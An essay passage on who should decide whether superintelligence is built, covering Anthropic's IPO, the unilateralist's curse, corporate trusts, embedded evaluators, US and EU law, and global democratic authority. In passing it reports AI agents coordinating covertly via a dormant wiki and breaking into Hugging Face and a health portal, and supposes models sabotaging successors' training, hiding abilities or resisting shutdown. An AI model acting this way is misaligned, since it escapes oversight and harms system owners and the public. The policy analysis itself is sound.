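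Moran reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion between January and September 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, close to the $85.7 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, raised in June. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Amodei's own shares, counting some options, as worth about $20 billion at the offer price. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which weakens their personal financial motive but not the company's.

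Anthropic has also made commitments that it can meet only by growing. Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is nearly twelve years of revenue at the July to September rate of about $17 billion a quarter. On Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company whose business depends on the process can't easily decide against pursuing it.

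Karpf, who studies political communication, believes Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". He predicts Anthropic will revise its safety proposals whenever they get in its way. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised the opposite. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and he argued that the money made it easier to do the right thing. Eleven days later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. That counts against Karpf's prediction, though it was a mild test for a company that, by Mowshowitz's account, already had $131 billion before the sale.

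The prospectus for the share sale warns of existential risks to humanity, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). An investor who reads the warning can refuse to buy, but the baker in Lagos bears the same risk without being able to refuse it, and she gets none of the profit.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for information about their models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an admission from Amodei's September essay. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball also describes how OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with one another, which the public learned from independent researchers rather than from OpenAI. Some secrecy is justified, since full details of a model's ability to design a virus would help potential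 attackers, but the company itself decides whether information is dangerous to release or merely embarrassing.

### Why one optimistic company is enough

Even if every company were honest, careful and indifferent to money, leaving the decision to them could go badly, because only one of them has to make a mistake.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Although he means well, he is the most optimistic member of the group and has in effect decided for everyone.

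Suppose five companies are each considering the same dangerous project, and everyone bears the result if any of them goes ahead. The project's true value is −1, so nobody should do it, but no company knows this. Each makes its own estimate and goes ahead if that estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

A company mistakenly goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five companies avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten companies, the figure is 82%.

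The result depends on how the companies make the decision. The table also shows what would happen to a good project, with a true value of +1:

| Rule | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of five may go ahead | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any of five may, if its estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| A majority of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
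| The five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Requiring every company's consent would block most good projects, because any one company could veto them. Averaging the companies' estimates works best because the errors mostly cancel out. If the companies can't share their estimates, each can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a better expected result before it acts. Bostrom and his colleagues similarly recommend that each member of such a group defer to some extent to the judgement of the others.

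Real companies don't make independent errors. Their researchers read the same papers and move between the same few employers, so they may all be wrong about the same thing. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistake would be 16% however many companies there were, and averaging their estimates wouldn't reduce it. Companies also probably err toward going ahead, because each profits from it. If that made every estimate half a point too high on average, one company would go wrong 31% of the time, and at least one of five would go wrong 84% of the time.

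The curse counts against the argument for several centres of power. Having several companies makes it harder for any one of them to rule everybody but easier for one to endanger everybody. Someone who mainly fears tyranny therefore has reason to want many developers, while someone who mainly fears losing control of AI should want few, or a rule that binds them all.

The companies can't simply adopt the majority rule among themselves. Rivals that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Ball notes that Amodei's coordination plan needs a narrow antitrust waiver from the US government. Even with a waiver, the majority would need a way to stop any company that disagreed.

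### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

If people outside an AI company can't overrule it, perhaps someone inside can. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must therefore consider the baker's interests, but under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

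The stronger device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. A special share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In principle, it could install a board that would dismiss Amodei or stop a training run. It can't give orders about a particular model, so its power is better suited to changing the company's leaders than to stopping a mistake that is days away.

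Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and elects the remaining directors. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. This is an advantage for safety because it protects the company from shareholders who want it to hurry, but it also prevents anyone from buying shares to slow Anthropic down.

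Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. It will be clear whether he is right about the trustees only if they oppose the founders on something important. Either way, they are a private group that the public didn't choose and can't dismiss. They may be a good check on the company's conduct, but the baker has no more say over them than over Amodei.

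OpenAI has tested a structure of this kind. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and when it later set up a business to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

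The board had every legal power it needed but lacked the support of the people whose work made the company valuable, many of whom stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. The board also explained itself badly, so the episode doesn't prove that no board could dismiss a popular chief executive. But the trustees at Anthropic would face the same threat, and if Mowshowitz is right, their opponents would also have a formal way to win.

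After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company and could still appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee of the foundation can block the release of a model, which is a more specific power than any the Anthropic trust has. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of these terms, so OpenAI can't abandon them as easily as a policy on its website. However, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors at first, and the power to block releases wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

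### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Amodei's 12 September proposal for embedded evaluators is meant to deal with secrecy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model isn't enough. Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release, but a dangerous model could do harm earlier, while the company was using it internally, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model is running. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Hugging Face supports its point.

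Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and a contract that let them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The negotiations were harder. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries the details:

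- Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.
- Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand that access later.

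These terms improve on the old ones, under which METR agreed to review part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR published that review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked from that report alone and that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers of such a review have to trust that the company would also have allowed a damning one to be published.

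Karpf's main objection concerns power. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also expects evaluators to apply for the jobs of the engineers they sit beside, who earn far more.

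Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly answers this by saying that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR has also traditionally relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies, whereas Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron. In his essay, Amodei asks governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, so he isn't proposing that the industry supervise itself forever. Karpf replies that Amodei favours only rules that would help Anthropic. Even if he is right, a rule that gave every laboratory outside evaluators would be worth having.

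Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people who have to read every incident report and design their own tests will inevitably miss things, though they will see far more than outsiders could before.

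The announced terms let METR inspect and publish, but give it no power to stop anything. If its staff found a dangerous training run under way, they could tell Anthropic's managers and eventually the public, but would depend on others to act. Anthropic also chose METR and can choose another evaluator. Evaluators of this kind make it harder for a company to hide bad decisions, which may deter some, but they leave the decisions to the company.

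### Asking the public how, but not whether

Companies have sometimes asked ordinary people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. The group was representative by age, gender, income and region. Researchers turned the results into a "public constitution", trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

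The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, but the public's set put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. According to Abiri, the model trained on the public's set showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. So public input was practical and didn't make the model worse.

The experiment had little lasting influence, however. Anthropic took one principle from it, on respecting people with disabilities, into Claude 3 in 2024, but the 79-page constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment. Abiri treats the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which overstates the disagreement, since a principle may be missing from one list only because nobody thought of it. His main objection doesn't depend on that figure. It is that publishing Claude's principles doesn't give Anthropic the authority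 to set them. The consultation didn't give it that authority either, because the company chose whom to ask, what to ask them and whether to use the answers. It asked only Americans, though people in dozens of countries use Claude.

In Obsolete, Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research", because companies ask people how they would adjust the technology and never whether it should exist. The 1,000 Americans could ask for a more impartial model, but not for a two-year wait or no model at all. Defenders of the exercise can reply that its organisers never claimed to settle whether the technology should exist. That is a fair defence, but it means that Anthropic can't cite the exercise as permission to build.

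In November 2026 Lovely asked Amodei whether the public anywhere would vote to build a machine designed to replace their own labour, or to allow recursive self-improvement. Amodei had just denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI, and said a constant theme of his essays was that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern it. Lovely is sure that no public would vote for either step, but he offers no evidence. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published the exchange.

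Lovely also writes that Amodei would apparently never accept a position fully subordinate to governments, and compares him to an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. This is a little unfair, because when CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would to "the right combination of governments". But he then retreated from "handing over" to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", and said it would take years. He has also written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If he is right about both timelines, the companies will have made the decision before anyone else can.

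## The case for and against giving the decision to national governments

A government can take some or all of this decision away from companies. The mildest option is to make them publish their safety tests, and the most drastic is to own the laboratory. The table ranks the options by how much of the decision each takes away from the company.

| Form of control | Who can stop a system | At what stage | On what evidence |
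|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Only the company | Any | The company's own account |
| Liability | A court, mostly by making the company pay | After someone is hurt | Proof of harm and usually of carelessness |
| Audits | Only the company, though an auditor can raise the alarm | Before release or all year round | Tests and records that outsiders have checked |
| Power to block a release | A regulator | Before or after release | Test results |
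| Limits on pace | A regulator | Before training or internal use | How capable the system is compared with its safeguards |
| Prohibition | The legislature | Before work begins | A definition written in advance |
| Public ownership | Whoever runs the project for the government | Every stage | Reports from the project's own staff |

A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on pace are the first option in the table that would let a regulator act before a dangerous system exists.

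### The laws in force in December 2026

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union lets a public body decide whether a company may build a frontier model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, so officials may learn about a dangerous model before its release, but they can't stop it. They can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every twelve minutes during the first nine months of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei describes both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws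 and says Anthropic helped pass all three.

Transparency helps legislators write better rules later, but a company can comply without telling the state much. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 calculations. The company must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

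The European Commission can reverse a release, but companies don't need its approval beforehand, and the EU AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company in San Francisco could train a dangerous model and use it only to design a successor, and the Commission would have little authority over it. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies offer many AI services to the public, but the tests are largely about political content and don't cover research either.

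The US government relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Accord focuses on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company could ignore the Accord without breaking the law. Trump's Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

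### What Amodei and OpenAI ask governments to do

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws until then because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have missed them. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. He added that advanced AI might soon be less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material, and would then need stricter rules.

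Five months later he asked for stricter rules. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

1. Frontier companies must assess the risks whenever they start to train a new model or to use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. A government agency or licensed testers must test the models, and regulators may block training and internal use as well as release.
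3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to develop later ones, except for safety work.
5. An agency sets thresholds of capability and blocks any model that passes one without matching improvements in safety.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei says the waiting period would work as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The wait would limit how often AI can help to build better AI. If each generation must wait 90 days before it works on the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the machines work. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself would allow 26, although Amodei has said that this wait could grow, according to The Straits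 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The waiting period doesn't limit how much more dangerous each generation is than the one before, so much depends on the fifth principle. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, which would hold back a well-protected model as much as a badly protected one. But Diario TI points out that he proposes no thresholds. A legislature that adopted the principle would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, or leave that to the agency.

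Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Complying with it wouldn't protect a company from being sued.

OpenAI's position is less clear. On 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that the company wanted binding federal rules, and Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) covered its appeal the same day in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Diario TI notes that this plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. An agreed limit might slow the whole field, but the companies would still choose it.

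### Congress after the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress meets in January. By early December, lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas should become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules, according to the Associated Press. The Commerce Department issued a binding rule on 16 November, but it was meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres and does not affect what American companies may build.

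The bill closest to Amodei's plan is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports and independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would give a public official power over building models as well as selling them, but only in an emergency. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency act earlier, which matters if a capable model can hide its abilities until it uses them.

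Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, is reworking it, so far without his agreement. Politico reported that her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and require companies to get approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before deploying advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison and several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. When Amodei published his five principles, Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO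 Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The bill broadly defines the systems it would ban as those that surpass human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to break into secured systems and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If breaking into secured systems were enough by itself, the bill would prohibit systems that already exist, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a system had to surpass human abilities in most fields, experts would disagree about whether anyone had built one. Engineers who risk prison deserve a clearer definition, which legislators could provide by naming particular tests.

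The bill's temporary pause is more precise. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 calculations until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on the president, who could shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules, or extend it for years by leaving posts empty.

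Other Democrats have narrower plans. Ro Khanna reportedly intends to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the federal government to have the power to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Yassamin Ansari has asked for a pause, new regulation and a ban on the first day of the new Congress.

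The election hasn't given Democrats the votes to pass a ban alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some cooperation is possible, since more than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus in November with a Republican among its three chairs, but a ban would need far more Republican support.

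### Whether regulators know enough and act fast enough

Regulators would depend on the companies for much of their information. Friedrich Hayek's argument that nobody can foresee which ideas will work applies to officials too, as Amodei acknowledges. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

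The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model, has failed in this way with a technology much better understood than AI. It let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX because Boeing had the engineers. The agency did not fully understand a new system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

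But the FAA did then ground the 737 MAX for 20 months and make Boeing change the design, which passengers could not have done themselves. A weak regulator is still better than none when it can learn from an accident. With AI, the first accident might leave no chance to learn from it, so the regulator would need to be right beforehand. It could partly compensate for its weakness by putting the burden of proof on companies. An agency could refuse a model whose developer couldn't explain its behaviour, just as a judge can see that a firm has failed to produce its accounts without being an accountant.

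Amodei writes that governments move slowly, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress spends on a law.

The danger of this slowness depends on what companies may do in the meantime. A slow regulator leaves the public exposed if companies may build until someone stops them, but only delays the companies and AI's benefits if they need permission first. The public could still lose a lot by waiting. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. At that pace, requiring a licence for frontier AI would in effect ban it, because a model would be obsolete before regulators approved it. Legislators could set a deadline, but they would then have to decide whether a model is approved or refused when the regulator misses it.

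### Rules that suit the companies they bind

Even a well-informed and quick regulator might serve the wrong people. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A few firms stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they organise and lobby for it, while the millions who pay for it each lose a little and rarely notice. Stigler thought established firms especially wanted rules that kept out competitors. His examples included the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

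A hostile opinion piece, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), accuses Amodei of wanting this kind of regulation. It quotes a critic who says Anthropic circulated sample legislation in Congress that defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations. Today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. A low threshold would burden smaller firms whose models are far from the frontier. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

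Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says its lobbying aims at minimal oversight, despite what Amodei writes in his essays. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws. These complaints differ, but both fit Stigler's theory, since a firm would like rules that restrain its rivals more than itself.

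The theory doesn't show that every rule a company supports is bad. Carmakers fought many safety rules that turned out to save lives, so regulators don't always do what an industry wants. Looking at whom a rule would bind is more useful than looking at who supports it. A threshold that rises as the most advanced models improve would spare small firms, and a power to block training would restrain Anthropic at least as much as its competitors. Hot Air also objects that the outside evaluators come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders. Amodei's plan would allow a government that shared this worry to employ its own evaluators.

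Companies can also gain influence through the officials above a regulator. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, had a customer in Singapore called Megaspeed that the Commerce Department suspected of smuggling. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that the department's agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, and CAISSI, the agency Amodei suggests for setting thresholds, is part of the Commerce Department.

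### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

A government can also be too strong. The best recent test of this is the early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, because the government wanted the company to loosen its limits.

Anthropic risked a defence contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The department had threatened to respond to a refusal by applying the supply chain label or invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

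Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

The department argued that the law and the elected government decide how the United States fights, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. It also said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement. The argument against a supplier veto is serious, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to approve each target.

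Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the department. It said today's models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human. It also said surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In June, Amodei added a broader fear that an automated army of drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

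The department was right that a company shouldn't make military policy. But a company that declines to sell a product for some purposes leaves the government free to buy from someone else, as the government did here. The threatened penalties went much further than changing supplier, and they were hard to reconcile with each other. If Claude was so essential that the government could compel Anthropic to supply it, it was odd to call the company a danger to the military's supply chain.

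This shows supporters of public control that a power to forbid AI is different from a power to demand it. The power to block a dangerous model would not let an agency use the model against the country's own citizens. The Defense Production Act might have let the government come closer to doing so, without any new decision by Congress about autonomous weapons.

A government could also abuse the power to forbid. An administration that labels a company a security risk during a contract dispute might also claim to have found a safety problem in the models of a company it disliked. Amodei therefore wants the law to limit the blocking power to the four dangers he names and to protect against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The courts would have to enforce those limits, and the conflicting rulings of March and April suggest that a company couldn't count on quick relief.

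### A single national project

Some people want the government to build advanced AI itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit that researches the transition to advanced AI, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were very unsure, but their best guess was that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

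A single project has a real advantage in safety, because it would end the race between American companies and leave only one group able to make a mistake. But a regulator that has to approve the project can reduce the risk too. Suppose, in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, that a regulator makes its own estimate of the project's value, with errors of the same size that are independent of the builders':

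| Arrangement | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, no regulator | 58% | Over 99% |
| One national project, no regulator | 16% | 84% |
| Five companies and a regulator | 9% | 84% |
| One national project and a regulator | 3% | 71% |

On these figures, five regulated companies are somewhat safer than a national project with no outside oversight. The advantage shrinks if the regulator relies on the companies' own evidence, since it will then tend to repeat their errors. The figures also don't account for how competition makes companies rush. A regulator would have to limit the pace of development to prevent this, whereas a single national project would have no domestic rival. But a national project might alarm China into racing harder.

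Government control would have mixed effects on secrecy. A government can guard one site better than several companies can guard many, but that site would be a more valuable target for spies. The government would also keep secrets from its own public. Jacob Coxon could resign and accuse his former employers on television, but an engineer who revealed as much about the dangers of a classified project could go to prison. METR would need the government's permission to publish anything.

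The strongest argument against a single project is that it could concentrate power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who might refuse. A leader with exclusive access to AI that could do those people's work would need far fewer of them. When several companies build advanced AI, no official controls all the best systems, and a company can say no, as Anthropic did. Several companies could still conspire with a government, but the conspiracy would be harder to hide because it would need more people.

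A national project would answer to elected politicians, which no company does. But the government would be regulating its own project. From the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of playing down the dangers, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate agency. A national AI project would need a separate regulator for the same reason, with the power to stop the project even if the president wanted it to continue.

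### Why public ownership isn't public authorisation

Public ownership of a laboratory would not by itself mean that the public had authorised the project. Ownership determines only who holds the assets and receives the profits.

The Manhattan Project was publicly owned, but the American public didn't know about it. Its managers hid its cost in other parts of the military budget. Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into wartime spending, began to ask about its factories but stopped when the Secretary of War asked him to. He got a full briefing only after he became president, less than three months before the Trinity test. The need for wartime secrecy may have justified this, but neither the voters nor most of their representatives had agreed to the risk.

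A private company could have public authorisation without public ownership if a legislature openly debated whether the company should build superintelligence and then licensed it to do so. The legislators would need to know the estimates of the risk and what they were being asked to permit. A vote to fund "AI research" would not be enough, because a legislator could support that with only uses such as weather forecasting in mind. The legislature would also need the power to withdraw the licence later.

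Even a careful vote of this kind would authorise the project only on behalf of one country's citizens. A baker in Lagos has no representative in Congress, whether Anthropic's shareholders or the American public own the laboratory.

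## Whether one country may decide for the world

Like the baker, most people at risk from superintelligence have no representative in Congress. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them voted to build it, the other 96% would have no say.

People outside the United States already face a small version of this problem. In 2026 Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians can complain to OpenAI or the US government, but they can't vote out anyone who decides what OpenAI may build.

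### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He started from the puzzle that a people can't decide by voting who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Most countries got their present membership through conquest, inheritance and luck. Goodin thought the best reason for people to vote together is that their decisions affect one another, and that reason often applies across borders too.

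Congress would put the people of Lagos at risk only if it licensed superintelligence, but their right to vote on the licence can't depend on how the vote turns out. Goodin therefore concluded that the principle covers everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

Many people find that absurd. In Nozick's example, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) proposed a more moderate version, in which people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. That would give the baker almost no say over American schools but as much say as any American over a risk of extinction. Proportionality doesn't fully answer Nozick,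 since a rejected suitor may have a great deal at stake. But the woman has a right to choose her husband, and nobody has a similar right to endanger the world.

The main rival, often called the all-subjected principle, holds that only people subject to a state's laws need a say in them. A state can tax and imprison its people, and letting them vote is part of what makes that acceptable. The baker isn't subject to American law, so on this view she doesn't need a vote in American elections.

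A case of cross-border pollution shows how people could be protected from another country's decisions without having a vote there. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The farmers had no vote in Canada, but their government took up their case. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and in 1941 an international tribunal set rules for running the smelter and ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The farmers seem to have gained more this way than they would have from a few hundred votes in a Canadian election.

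But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which existed only because the fumes had already done damage. After extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay compensation. To protect outsiders from that kind of risk, the all-subjected principle would have to give them some way to object before anyone takes it, which is close to giving them a say. A defender of the principle could also argue more directly that outsiders should have a say. If an American superintelligence worked and gave its owners power over every other country, the baker would be subject to them whether or not American law mentioned her.

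The all-affected principle doesn't automatically favour stopping, because a dying patient in Lagos has as much at stake in a decision not to build AI as the baker has in a decision to build it.

### People who don't exist yet

If the 10^16 people who may one day live on Earth also had votes, they would outvote the living by more than a million to one. But extinction may not wrong them. If AI kills everyone in 2030, the people who would have lived in 2130 never exist, so things have not gone badly for any of them. The loss of all those lives might still be the worst thing about extinction, but that is a claim about the value of the future, and it doesn't imply that anyone has a right to a say.

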